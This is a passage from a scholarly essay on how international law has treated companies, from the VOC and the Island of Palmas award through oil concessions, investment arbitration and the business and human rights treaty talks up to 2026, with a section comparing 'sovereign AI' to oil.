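An arbitrator applied both exclusions in a single case in 1928. Palmas, or Miangas, is a small island about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the nearest islands of what was then the Dutch East Indies. When the American general Leonard Wood landed there in January 1906, he was surprised to see a Dutch flag on the beach, because the United States believed it had acquired the island from Spain, along with the Philippines, in 1898. The United States and the Netherlands eventually gave the dispute to a single arbitrator, the Swiss jurist Max Huber, whose award is the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928). The two governments had agreed beforehand that the island must belong to one of them, so nobody asked whether it might belong to the people who lived there.

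The United States based its claim on Spain's discovery of the island, a treaty of 1648 and the island's closeness to the Philippines. Huber answered that Spain could not hand over more rights than it had. Discovery gave at most an incomplete title, which a state had to complete by actually taking control, and no rule entitled a country to an island just because it was near. Title depended on the "continuous and peaceful display" of a state's authority. The Netherlands therefore had to show that it had governed Palmas, and its evidence for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries came almost entirely from the VOC.

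From 1677 the VOC made a series of contracts with the rulers of Tabukan and Taruna, two principalities on the island of Sangi that at different times claimed Palmas. The contracts treated each ruler as a vassal who held his principality from the company. The 1677 contract required the ruler to keep out foreigners, Spaniards in particular, and to tolerate no religion except Dutch Protestantism. In 1701 the VOC issued rules on criminal justice for Tabukan that expressly covered Miangas and reserved the death penalty to the company.

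The United States questioned whether a trading company could do any of this validly under international law. Huber replied that the VOC's acts of colonisation must be "entirely assimilated" to acts of the Dutch state, for three reasons. States had given chartered companies public powers to acquire and run colonies. The VOC's charter of 1602 allowed it to make political agreements. And Spain had accepted this in the Treaty of Münster of 1648, which extended Spain's peace with the Netherlands to the Dutch companies' friends and allies among other peoples. Huber accepted that some of the company's contracts were ordinary business, and that a tribunal would have to decide case by case which were public and which were commercial.

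He treated the agreements themselves differently. The local rulers were not recognised members of the community of nations, so contracts with them were not treaties and could not create treaty rights and obligations. The contracts were still "facts" that international law sometimes had to take into account. He wrote that such a contract was more like an internal arrangement for running a colony, which left the existing rulers some autonomy, and was not an agreement between equals. If the arrangement worked in practice, the colonial power's control over the ruler became the basis of its sovereignty against other states.

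The Netherlands could thus use the contracts to argue against the United States, but the rulers of Tabukan had no treaty rights under them against the Netherlands. Huber also used later evidence, including a tax of one florin on each man on the island over eighteen. He admitted that the record had large gaps. In 1895 a Dutch official reported that, according to the islanders, no European had ever been there before him. But Spain had shown no sign of governing the island, and Huber awarded it to the Netherlands.

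Huber's treatment of the local rulers is the weaker part of his reasoning. He wrote that the "Potentates, Nations and Peoples" of the 1648 treaty necessarily included native princes. Spain and the Netherlands had therefore described these rulers as parties to alliances, which is hard to reconcile with his view that their agreements could never have been treaties. He judged seventeenth-century agreements by a membership test that came to dominate the law much later.

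Huber's treatment of the Dutch East India Company has held up better. The headnote to the United Nations' reprint of his award, *Island of Palmas case* (1928), lists "Dutch East India Company as subject of international law" among its topics, but his text supports a narrower reading, in which the company could change the legal position because it was using the Dutch state's powers. The same reasoning would not apply to a company that had received no public powers, and modern rules on attribution raise much the same difficulty.

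### Firestone in Liberia

If a company's public acts belong to its home state and the rest of its business is private, little of international law applies to the company itself. Lustig (2020), in *Veiled Power*, a history of companies in international law from 1886 to 1981, argues that this arrangement protected companies. In her account, international law helped them by treating sovereignty as a public matter and property as a private one, whereas the usual account is that it failed to reach them. States could then take back the power to govern while companies kept the profitable part of the business.

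Lustig starts with the Royal Niger Company. Alter (2023), a political scientist who reviewed Lustig's book, reports that the company received extensive exclusive rights when it lost its charter and did very well from the exchange, while African brokers on the coast suffered. According to *Setting the Scene*, the chapter on this episode, legal commentators then stopped debating companies for almost a century. Lustig does not conclude from their silence that the law had become irrelevant to companies.

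Her clearest case is Firestone, an American tyre maker that set up rubber plantations in Liberia in the 1920s. Too few people would work there willingly, so chiefs and government officials supplied forced workers for a fee. This let Firestone maintain that it was simply paying employees. Liberia had formally banned slavery. The Slavery Convention, in force from 1927, made each state responsible for suppressing slavery on its own territory and did not directly prohibit forced labour by private employers. As rumours about the plantations spread, the League of Nations sent a commission of inquiry under the British doctor Cuthbert Christy. According to Tzouvala's *On Legal Sublimations*, another review of the book, the commission also placed the duty to end slavery on the state rather than on private employers.

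According to Alter, officials in Geneva had discussed whether a company that practised forced labour could be directly accountable under international law, and repeatedly decided not to demand this. A second investigation, the Brunot Report of 1932, described how far Liberia depended on Firestone for debt and credit. Lustig argues that this exposed the weakness of the whole approach, which assumed that a government could control the companies on its soil.

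Liberia was a full member of the Family of Nations and so the legal equal of the United States. That equality made it responsible for what happened on its territory, including practices that served Firestone, a company it owed money to and depended on. Liberia is therefore a closer precedent than Bengal for a dependent state today. But Liberian officials also profited from forced labour, and an inquiry that blamed only Firestone would have excused them.

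Lustig's critics mostly accept her account of what happened but ask why it happened. Alter finds no direct evidence of why lawyers and officials kept choosing to protect companies, and suggests that they may have felt unable to impose duties that states had never defined. Tzouvala asks whether these were free choices, or whether something about the corporation's legal form makes it easy to overlook.

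Another, simpler explanation is that under Oppenheim's doctrine no private person had duties under international law, so Firestone was in the same position as every other private person. This explanation works for the 1920s but less well after 1945. By then the law no longer treated states as the only possible wrongdoers, yet prosecutors at Nuremberg indicted individual German industrialists and not their companies.

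### Whether the rule ended private war and private rule

One defence of the state-only rule is that it put an end to companies that fought wars and governed people. Huber's award supplies much of the argument. He wrote that a state's exclusive right to govern its territory brings with it a duty to protect the rights of other states there, including those they claim for their citizens. If a company could hold territory in its own name, it could harm another state's citizens without owing that state any such duty, and the state that had licensed the company could deny responsibility. On Huber's approach, the Netherlands could not accept the VOC's islands while disowning the company's conduct.

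The rule also gave companies less reason to fight for territory, because they could no longer keep what they won. The East India Company had kept Bengal for about a century, but the British South Africa Company learned in 1918 that the territory it had conquered had never belonged to it.

The dates suggest that the rule had less effect than this. A German jurist, Heimburger, had already defended the doctrine on company acquisitions in 1888, five years before the war against Lobengula. Minerals and farmland were worth fighting for even without sovereignty, and the Privy Council's promise of repayment made governing less risky. North Borneo remained under its company until the Japanese invasion and became a Crown colony only in 1946. Governments ended company rule when they wanted direct control, as Britain did on the Niger, and the doctrine justified a change they were making for other reasons.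 It may have done more to prevent company rule from returning, since a company that seized territory now would need either a state to adopt the seizure or enough recognition to become a state itself.

The Congo shows how much harm the second possibility could do. Leopold's agents forced people to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who did not bring in enough. He could do this as the sovereign of a recognised state, because other governments had a legal reason to leave such a state's internal affairs alone. Protest abroad eventually made his position untenable, but there was no legal way to remove him, and his private rule ended only when Belgium agreed to take over the territory.

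## New states and multinational companies, 1945 to the 1990s

By 1945 companies governed very little territory, but they still owned the oil fields, mines, plantations and telephone networks of many countries that were about to become independent. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 127 in 1970, and most of the new members were former colonies. Each had the same legal status as its former ruler, but many had inherited contracts that left a foreign company in control of their main export for decades.

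### Equal status and foreign ownership

Under the typical oil contract, called a concession, a government gave a company the exclusive right to find and sell the oil in a large area, often for fifty years or more, in return for a royalty. The government had an equal vote in the General Assembly but little say over how much oil its country produced or at what price. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* quotes a historian's remark that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil. When Iranians complained about their share of the profits, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company answered with formulas for calculating royalties, which kept the negotiations focused on the size of the payments rather than on who should control the oil.

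The General Assembly took up the complaint in a 1962 resolution on permanent sovereignty over natural resources. It declared that peoples and nations have a right to their natural wealth, to use for their own development and well-being. It accepted that governments could nationalise foreign property if they paid compensation, but called on them to honour investment agreements they had freely made. Capital-importing and capital-exporting states could both vote for this, but they spent the next thirty years disagreeing over whether the rights of governments or the protections for investors mattered more.

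Foreign ownership could also threaten a country's politics, as it did in Chile. Chile had been independent since the early nineteenth century, but newer states saw that the same might happen to them. International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate, ran the Chilean telephone company, one of its biggest earners abroad. According to *ITT in Chile*, written about eighteen months after the events, the company also owned hotels in the country, made telephone equipment and printed directories, and had contracted for a $140 million expansion. On 4 September 1970 Salvador Allende, a Marxist whose coalition planned to nationalise large foreign firms, came first in the presidential election. He did not win a majority, so Congress had to choose the president seven weeks later.

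ITT had already given at least $350,000 to a conservative candidate, after the CIA advised it on how to pass the money on. It now offered the American government up to $1 million towards a plan to keep Allende out. John McCone, an ITT director who had once run the CIA, took the offer to Washington. The CIA in turn suggested that American companies put pressure on the Chilean economy, but ITT's executives thought this unworkable. These efforts failed, and according to testimony before the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, the Chilean Congress elected Allende on 24 October by 153 votes to 35. On the same day, the General Assembly adopted the Friendly Relations Declaration, under which every state may freely choose its political system.

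The American government then approved $7 million in secret support for Allende's opponents. ITT's part became public in 1972. In the Tax Justice Network's *Jack Blum ITT and Chile* (2024), the former Senate investigator Jack Blum recalls that the discovery began with a scandal over an antitrust case, in which a lobbyist's memo had surfaced. The search for documents turned up many more ITT papers, some of which suggested that the company had interfered directly in the Chilean election. A Senate subcommittee questioned ITT's executives in March 1973. The CIA's review of the transcript, *Text of Senate ITT Hearings 20, 21 and 22 March 1973*, noted that the senators had treated McCone with the most deference. It listed William Merriam of ITT's Washington office as one of the two "most evasive and stumbling" witnesses.

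The Chilean army overthrew Allende that September. Sobel (2023), in *ITT Actions Cause Suspicion of Involvement in a Chilean Coup*, writes that ITT's representatives took part in attempts to destabilise his government. But the evidence against the company mostly concerns its efforts to keep him from office in 1970 and its lobbying in 1971, the period covered by the subcommittee's report, *The International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71* (1973). This evidence does not establish that ITT was involved in the coup.

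ITT could pay for a campaign by itself, but it needed the US government for anything more. The greater danger to Chile was therefore that a company could bring in its home state, and on this point the law of sovereign equality favored Chile. The Friendly Relations Declaration prohibited most of what the United States did, but it placed no such prohibition on ITT, whose payments broke no rule of international law.

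### Anglo-Iranian Oil: a contract is not a treaty

Iran had never been a colony, but foreigners there had long lived under capitulations, treaties that exempted them from local courts. Iran denounced these treaties in 1927 and began to negotiate new ones based on equality. In November 1932 it cancelled the main British oil concession. Britain complained to the Council of the League of Nations, which appointed a rapporteur to mediate. In April 1933 Iran and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed Anglo-Iranian, signed a new concession.

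Iran nationalised its oil industry in the spring of 1951. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company could not itself sue in the International Court of Justice, so Britain took up its case by diplomatic protection, in which a state adopts its national's complaint as its own claim against another state. The Court first had to decide whether it had jurisdiction. Iran had accepted its jurisdiction only for disputes over treaties, and the judges concluded that this meant only treaties Iran had accepted after September 1932.

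Britain therefore needed a later treaty, and argued that the 1933 concession was one. It said the document was both a contract with the company and an agreement between the two governments, because it had settled their dispute before the League. In the *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), the International Court of Justice held that it was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain had not signed it, and under it Iran could claim nothing from Britain and owed Britain nothing. Filing the text with the League did not make it a treaty.

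Britain also relied on Iran's 1934 treaty with Denmark, which promised Danes treatment in line with international law. Britain's own treaties with Iran, from 1857 and 1903, entitled British subjects to whatever Iran gave the most favoured nation. The judges replied that Britain could invoke the Danish treaty only through those two treaties, which were too early to count. They held by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, with the British judge, Arnold McNair, in the majority.

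Under the decision, a company gained no standing in international law by signing a contract with a government, and its home state gained no treaty rights from the contract. This protected Iran's equality with Britain, which would have meant less if every large contract with a British firm had also bound Iran to the British state. The judges never decided whether the nationalisation was lawful.

The company had other means of pressure. In August and September 1952 it placed notices in newspapers and shipping journals to correct any "misunderstanding" about the judgment, as Norouzi (2023) records in *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Reiterates Threat (1952)*. It sued buyers of Iranian oil in national courts, and in 1953 a court in the British colony of Aden awarded it the cargo of a tanker, the *Rose Mary*. Iran could sell hardly any of the oil it now owned. In August 1953, a coup organised by American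 and British intelligence removed the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, who had argued Iran's case in person in The Hague. A year later, a consortium of Western companies took over running the industry.

### Barcelona Traction: a company belongs to the state that incorporated it

Barcelona Traction owned companies that supplied electricity in Catalonia. Its founders had incorporated it in Toronto, but Belgium said that Belgians held 88 per cent of its shares. In 1948 a court in the Spanish town of Reus declared it bankrupt, and its business later passed to a group around the financier Juan March. Canada protested to Spain for several years and then stopped. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders and put the net value of the lost business at about $88 million.

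The International Court of Justice (1970) dismissed the claim by fifteen votes to one without deciding whether Spain had done anything wrong. It started from domestic law, because domestic law creates companies and international law had no rules of its own on the relation between a company and its shareholders. In domestic legal systems, a wrong to a company may cost the shareholders money, but it infringes only the company's rights. The right to complain therefore belonged to the company's own state, which by long practice was the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it had its registered office. In this case, that state was Canada.

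Belgium argued that this left the shareholders with no protector. The judges replied that Canada still had the right to claim but had chosen not to use it. A state that takes up a national's case asserts its own right, so it may stop at any time, even for political reasons, without explaining why. If every shareholder's state could also sue, Spain might settle with Canada and then face a claim from Belgium over the same facts. The judges also had little sympathy for investors who choose a country of incorporation for tax reasons and later regret how that country handles their claims.

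The judgment gave a company a nationality but no power to enforce its rights against a foreign state, so the company depended entirely on its home state's government for that. The rule also made the home state easy to identify, however widely a company spread its business or its shares, which helps governments know whom to negotiate with. But the judgment settles only which state may protect a company and does not make that state responsible for what the company does abroad. Canada could therefore have pressed Spain on Barcelona Traction's behalf without accepting any responsibility for the company's conduct in Catalonia.

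The judges noted that some treaties and contracts gave companies a right to defend their interests against states without relying on their home state. No such instrument was in force between Belgium and Spain, but Libya had signed contracts of this kind.

### Texaco v. Libya: a company with some international capacity

Between 1955 and 1968 two American companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic, acquired fourteen oil concessions in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi's government, which took power in 1969, nationalised 51 per cent of their business in 1973 and the rest in 1974. It promised compensation, but the committee that was to set the amount apparently never met.

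The concessions' arbitration clause allowed the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint a sole arbitrator if Libya failed to appoint its own. Libya refused to appoint one, arguing that nationalisation had ended the clause along with the rest of the concessions. The President appointed René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, who heard the case in Geneva without Libya and gave his award on 19 January 1977.

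Dupuy had to explain why Libya could not end a contract made under its own law by changing that law. The contracts were governed by the principles of Libyan law that it shared with international law and, where there were none, by general principles of law. *Enteignung und Aufhebung von Erdölkonzessionen* (1979), a German commentary on the award, lists the three features that led him to treat the contracts as international: this choice of law, the clause sending disputes to international arbitration, and the contracts' purpose of economic development. Such contracts drew their binding force from international law, so a Libyan decree could not cancel them.

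According to the excerpts in TransLex's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Company v. The Government of the Libyan Arab Republic* (1977), Dupuy held that the private party had "specific international capacities" only for interpreting and performing the contract. The companies could therefore rely on international law themselves, without asking the United States to act for them, but they did not become states and their contracts did not become treaties. Of the three decisions, this one gives the clearest example of partial international personality for a company.

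Dupuy accepted that any state may nationalise property, but he distinguished this general power from a promise not to use it against a particular party. Libya had granted the concessions for at least fifty years, and one clause barred later changes in its petroleum regulations from affecting the companies' rights without their consent. In his view, Libya had exercised its sovereignty by making this promise, so it could not cite sovereignty as a reason for breaking it. He also rejected Libya's reliance on General Assembly resolutions about natural resources, including those from the campaign for a New International Economic Order, the developing countries' programme for fairer terms of trade and investment. He ordered Libya to perform the contracts. *International Arbitral Tribunal* (Von Mehren, 1978), an introduction to the English text, describes this as the first such order in an arbitration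 over a development contract.

The argument about promises has merit. A government that can never bind itself will find it hard to borrow or attract investors, and states routinely bind later governments by treaty. The concessions also followed a model contract attached to Libya's own petroleum law of 1955, so the companies had not slipped in the terms. But King Idris's government had signed most of them within a few years of independence, and they would have bound every later government on the country's main source of income until at least the 2000s. If sovereign equality exists to protect a people's self-government, these concessions signed away a large part of what it protects to private companies.

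The step from contract to international law is weaker. Dupuy inferred the contracts' international status partly from the arbitration clause, then used that status to protect them from Libyan law. The German commentary accepts his result but disputes some of his reasoning. For example, he argued that Libya's immunity as a state kept the proceedings outside Swiss law, but a state can waive its immunity, and a national court can help when a witness will not appear. Dupuy also decided alone, after hearing only one side, although he considered a memorandum setting out Libya's objections. In a similar dispute between BP and Libya, another sole arbitrator had decided in 1973 that the company could claim only damages.

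The companies settled in September 1977 for $152 million worth of Libyan crude oil, delivered over fifteen months, and did not get their concessions back.

### The code of conduct that governments abandoned

Chile took the ITT affair to the United Nations. In July 1972, at Chile's request, the Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General to appoint experts to study multinational companies. That December, Allende told the General Assembly that such companies were in open conflict with states. The experts recommended a permanent body, and at the end of 1974 the Council created the Commission on Transnational Corporations, with 48 member governments and a research centre to support it. The Commission's main task became a code of conduct, which governments began to negotiate in 1977.

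Developing countries wanted a binding code that would require companies to obey the host country's laws, respect its economic goals, disclose information about their business and stay out of local politics. Western governments, home to most of the companies, wanted voluntary guidelines. They insisted that the code also set out what host governments owed investors, including fair treatment and proper compensation. The Soviet bloc supported strict rules for Western firms but did not want them to cover its own state enterprises.

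By 1980 the negotiators had agreed that the code would cover both how companies behaved and how governments treated them. They then settled much of the text on company conduct. They found it harder to agree on the treatment of companies, especially on whether host governments had to meet a standard set by international law. Latin American governments had long held that a foreign investor was entitled only to the same treatment as a citizen, in the same courts. Western governments thought equal treatment was worthless in a country whose courts treated everyone badly.

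Western governments could wait longer for a code than developing countries could. Without one, Western companies could carry on as before, and their governments had already adopted voluntary guidelines in 1976 through the OECD, the organisation of industrial countries. After the debt crisis of 1982, many developing countries could no longer borrow from banks and began competing for foreign investment. Governments that had wanted to restrain companies like ITT now worried about deterring investment. The collapse of the Soviet bloc removed another supporter of strict rules. In 1992 the President of the General Assembly consulted governments and reported that no consensus was possible, and the negotiations ended. The UN closed the research centre as a separate body the same year.

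The failure suggests that formal equality was of limited help in making new rules. Developing countries had a large majority in the General Assembly, but a binding code needed the consent of the few states where the companies were based, and those states had good reasons to withhold it. Agreement on duties for companies may still have been possible, since states came close on the wording.

### Companies as claimants against states

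Western governments instead used treaties to obtain most of what they had wanted for investors. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern bilateral investment treaty in 1959, and in 1965 the World Bank sponsored a convention that set up a centre for arbitration between investors and states. The number of bilateral investment treaties rose from fewer than 400 at the end of the 1980s to more than 1,800 ten years later. Many of the governments that signed them had supported the UN code.

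In a typical investment treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly, protect their property and compensate them for expropriation. Each state also agrees in advance to arbitrate with any investor from the other. A company accepts this offer by filing a claim, so it needs neither a contract with the host government nor its home government's permission. In an International Chamber of Commerce arbitration over losses in Libya, the agreement to arbitrate was Article 8 of the investment treaty between Turkey and Libya. The company usually picks one arbitrator and the state another, and the two sides or an outside body choose the third.

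In 1990, a company won a case based solely on such a treaty for the first time. Sri Lankan security forces had destroyed a shrimp farm in which a Hong Kong company had invested, during an operation against rebels. The tribunal awarded the company $460,000 because the government had failed to protect its investment. Some later agreements give the host state little chance to contest the result. The *Final Arbitral Award* (2013) in a dispute between a Kuwaiti company and Libya, under an agreement on Arab investment, states that it is immediately enforceable and cannot be appealed.

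This changed the position that the judges had described in *Barcelona Traction*. A company no longer depended on its home state to bring a claim, and many treaties protected shareholders too. But the treaties gave companies rights without matching duties. A company could bring a claim against the host state for breaking the treaty, but the state could seldom bring one against the company, which had made no promises in the treaty. People harmed by an investment had no right to claim. Most early treaties also contained no human rights duties for investors. A host government might have to pay a foreign company for a regulation that cut its profits, while local companies under the same regulation had no such remedy.

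Defenders of investment arbitration answer that a government should not be the judge of its own case. A foreign company that builds a power station cannot take it away, so it is exposed to every later change of policy, and it has no vote. Local courts may be independent, but the company can't count on it. In *Barcelona Traction*, for example, Belgium's complaint was largely about the Spanish courts themselves. Belgium cited Spain's own estimate of 2,736 court orders as evidence that the company had tried the remedies available there, and complained that the company had still never received a proper hearing.

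They can also point out that arbitration keeps the company's home state out of the dispute. In 1951 the quarrel over Iran's oil became a confrontation between Britain and Iran. If the company had been able to bring its own claim, Britain would at least have had less excuse to intervene. Weak states benefit too, because an arbitrator, unlike a home state, cannot send a warship or organise a coup.

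A host state doesn't need a treaty to impose duties on a company, because it can tax, regulate and prosecute the company on its own territory. This is a fair answer if the state has working institutions and other investors to turn to. It is less convincing for a country as dependent on one company as Liberia was on Firestone, since such a country can hardly risk enforcing its laws against that company. Investors' fear of local courts justifies an impartial tribunal, but it does not explain why only investors should be able to bring claims there.

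### "Sovereign AI" and sovereign oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* uses the history of oil to examine a newer promise, that a country can buy independence in AI from a foreign supplier. Its evidence on AI is mainly the suppliers' own publicity: posts tagged "sovereign" on Nvidia's corporate blog from 2019 to December 2025, and material from cloud companies and model developers including Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The paper sorts the suppliers' claims by four meanings of sovereignty taken from the political scientist Stephen Krasner: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. It then compares the claims with historians' accounts of Anglo-Iranian and Aramco.

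Its main lesson is that a country gains little control from owning an industry it lacks the knowledge to run. Oil producers still depended on foreign expertise after they nationalised their industries, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while engineering and research stayed abroad. The paper describes a similar risk in Nvidia's training of more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Some of what they learn will be useful with any supplier, but some may tie them to Nvidia's products. For instance, Nvidia's NeMo software is open source, but using it commercially requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

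The paper therefore proposes measuring how much technology a project transfers. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on the training, research and wages they provide in Saudi Arabia. A similar score for AI could separate general skills from skill with one company's tools, and record whether local institutions can modify a model without the supplier. The paper also applies the 1962 resolution to data, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described as a natural resource that countries should refine for themselves. Because the resolution ties sovereignty over resources to the people's well-being, the paper argues that a government should trace what companies do with the data and who benefits, not just keep the data inside the border.

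The comparison has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. An oil company came for something already in the country, whereas an AI company offers to bring the valuable thing with it. The paper argues that AI companies also take things out, such as data and cheap labour for labelling it. It reports that one labelling firm paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu, an Indian language. But publicity material shows only how companies describe their projects. To find out how dependent a government has become, a researcher would need the contracts and an estimate of the cost of changing supplier.

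Nationalisation, the oil producers' strongest tool, may also be less useful against AI companies. When Libya took over its oil fields, it gained something that would earn money for decades. A government that seized a data centre would get chips that become outdated within years, and it would have no claim to newer models or chips. Its position might be closer to Iran's after 1951, when the government held the wells and the refinery but could not find enough buyers or tankers.

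## Whether companies owe duties under international law, 1998 to 2026

In August 1998, six years after governments abandoned the UN code of conduct, the UN Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights began drafting rules for companies again. Its 26 members sat as independent experts, not government delegates, and did not need the consent of the companies' home states to write a text. They could therefore propose a full list of direct duties, which are obligations that international law places on a company itself rather than through a state's domestic law.

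### The draft Norms and the Guiding Principles

The Sub-Commission approved its *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* in August 2003. The Norms left states with the main responsibility for human rights, but each company had to respect, protect and help fulfil the same rights within its own "sphere of activity and influence". The text covered forced labour, wages, consumer safety, bribery and the environment. It also provided for UN monitoring and for compensation to people a company had harmed.

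Business organisations, led by the International Chamber of Commerce, objected that the Norms handed the work of governments to private firms. Many governments agreed. In April 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the intergovernmental body above the Sub-Commission, said that it had never asked for the document, that the draft had no legal standing, and that the experts should not use it to monitor anyone.

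A year later Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, appointed the Harvard political scientist John Ruggie to look for an approach that governments and companies would accept. Ruggie rejected the Norms in his first report, in 2006. He thought the drafters had taken duties written for states and declared them binding on companies without showing any legal basis. He also objected to measuring a company's responsibility by its influence. If a company's duties grow with its influence, a government can neglect its own duties and leave a rich company to take them over, and the two can then dispute which of them was responsible.

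Ruggie's alternative was the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed without a vote in June 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm they are involved in. Victims should have access to a remedy. Ruggie chose the word "responsibility" because he did not mean a legal duty. Companies meet this responsibility partly through "human rights due diligence", a business procedure for finding and reducing harm, which differs from the due diligence that international law requires of states.

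Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Big Tech Companies' Obligations under International Human Rights Law* (2025) that this responsibility is direct and not derived from states' obligations. Under the commentary to Principle 11, it exists independently of what states are able or willing to do, and over and above national law. Principle 12 refers companies to the main human rights instruments, whether or not the states where they operate have joined them. But the Guiding Principles give no legal source for the responsibility, and Ruggie traced it only to the basic expectations of society. A company that ignores those expectations may lose customers or investors, but it does not break a rule that a court could enforce.

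### Treaty talks since 2014

On 26 June 2014, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa to set up a working group to write a legally binding instrument on transnational corporations and other businesses. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. China, India and Russia voted in favour, while the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan voted against. As with the code of conduct, most of the opponents were home states of large companies.

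The treaty would bind states rather than companies, although its supporters often describe it as binding companies. Under the draft of July 2023, states would have to pass laws that prevent abuse by businesses, make businesses check for it, and hold them liable for it. A company could be liable even if no individual employee was. Victims could bring claims in domestic courts, and a committee would monitor how well states complied. Shany concludes that the draft still centres on states, since it neither applies human rights law to companies directly nor lets victims take a company to an international body.

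One clause goes further than the Guiding Principles and would require states to ensure that a business takes steps to prevent abuse by third parties it "controls, manages or supervises". Shany thinks this could matter a great deal for technology companies, which work through long chains of suppliers and customers. The clause would probably cover a contractor that labels data to a developer's instructions. It is less clear that a developer "supervises" a police force that rents its model, although the developer may be able to see how the police use the model and could end their access.

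By the twelfth session, governments had discussed the whole draft but had not agreed on it. ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* reports that in October 2025 they negotiated Articles 12 to 24 and discussed 13 rewordings of Articles 4 to 11 proposed by the chair, the Ecuadorian diplomat Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025), written for a network of Catholic development agencies, counts 63 participating states. Only 35 attended a consultation on the preamble and definitions in May 2026, and Franciscans International's *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* describes them as divided.

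The twelfth session met in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Rusca (2026), in *¡Jaque mate! La larga marcha contra la impunidad de las transnacionales*, reports that states unanimously approved the chair's recommendations for a new draft, three more consultations and another round of negotiations in October 2027. They adopted no treaty. Campaigners had also asked for an international court that could try companies. Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, writes that the idea is gaining support in Geneva. The campaign says Cuba and Palestine supported it, but governments did not agree to create the court.

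Unanimity on a timetable is weak evidence of support for the text. Governments that dislike the treaty have mostly held back instead of voting against it, and the European Union attended many of the earlier rounds without a mandate to negotiate. On the opening day, two Austrian organisations told their government in Südwind's *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026) that it could no longer stay silent. CIDSE called the engagement of the EU and its members crucial, and asked negotiators to put substance before speed. Negotiators are under some time pressure because the UN Human Rights Council authorised the extra consultations for only three years, starting in 2025.

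The draft UN treaty covers business enterprises in general, including technology companies, which campaigners already have in mind. In Friends of the Earth International's *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, a spokeswoman lists Palantir, an American data-analysis company, alongside the oil companies Chevron and Total. But the draft's main provisions are about abuse of people's rights and how victims can sue. They contain no special rules for AI models or cloud services, and a government that lost access to either would not count as a victim under the draft.

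### Human rights law and large technology companies

Shany thinks human rights law fits technology companies less well than it fits other businesses. They operate in so many countries, and change their products so fast, that most states cannot regulate them alone. They affect the speech and privacy of billions of people. Some newer rights, such as having a human review an automated decision, also require actions that only the company can take and that most states never took.

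He assesses three attempts to extend human rights law to these companies. One is the Guiding Principles and the draft treaty. Another is self-regulation, and his main example is Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Meta promised in 2021 to respect the main human rights treaties, and its Oversight Board reviews decisions about users' posts much as a human rights court would review a state's conduct. The Board identifies the right at stake, usually freedom of expression, and asks whether Meta's rule was clear, had a legitimate aim, and restricted speech no more than necessary. It cites UN committees and its own earlier cases.

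Shany finds this body of decisions impressive, but Meta decides which questions the Board may review, can ignore its policy recommendations, and could stop funding it. No other large technology company had joined the Board or built an equivalent when he wrote. The approach also works best for speech, because a platform that deletes a post acts much like a government censor. Shany doubts the approach carries over easily to automated decisions or cloud services, where the company's power over a person has no close parallel in what states do.

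The Human Rights Council's special rapporteurs, independent experts who report on particular rights, normally examine governments, but some have also addressed companies directly. David Kaye, the rapporteur on freedom of expression until 2020, wrote reports that told companies how to handle encryption, surveillance and hate speech, and he went to Silicon Valley to research one of them. He and his successor, Irene Khan, also sent companies the kind of letters that governments receive. By 2023 the office had sent at least 14 about individual complaints, to recipients including Google, TikTok, Telegram and the spyware maker NSO Group. The companies replied only sporadically. A government that ignores a rapporteur may still face a treaty committee, a regional court and the limits set by its own constitution, while a company faces few of these checks.

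In Shany's account, all three attempts share the same weaknesses. They rely on companies volunteering, as do the safety commitments that AI developers have made to governments. They also favour free expression over other digital rights, offer few remedies, and have weak enforcement. He finds no clear theory of why human rights law should bind companies directly, or of how duties written for states should change when applied to companies. Still, he takes the EU's laws on data, platforms and AI as evidence that regulation is feasible where states cooperate. This helps countries inside the EU, but a small country outside it has no comparable market to use as leverage over a company.

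### What courts have held

No general treaty imposes direct duties on companies, so people who say companies harmed them have asked judges to find such duties in existing law. Most have done so in the United States, where the Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue over wrongs that violate the law of nations.

In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, Nigerians from the Ogoni region alleged that Shell's local subsidiary had helped the army attack their villages in the 1990s. A federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2010 that the Alien Tort Statute did not allow suits against companies. The majority found that customary international law, the practices states follow because they believe they are bound to, did not make companies liable. International tribunals since Nuremberg had tried only individuals, not companies. Judge Pierre Leval agreed that the claim should fail, but for other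 reasons. He argued that international law prohibits certain conduct and leaves each country to decide who must pay compensation, so the lack of an international rule on corporate liability did not make companies immune. He warned that the majority's view would let anyone keep the profits of slavery by setting up a company first.

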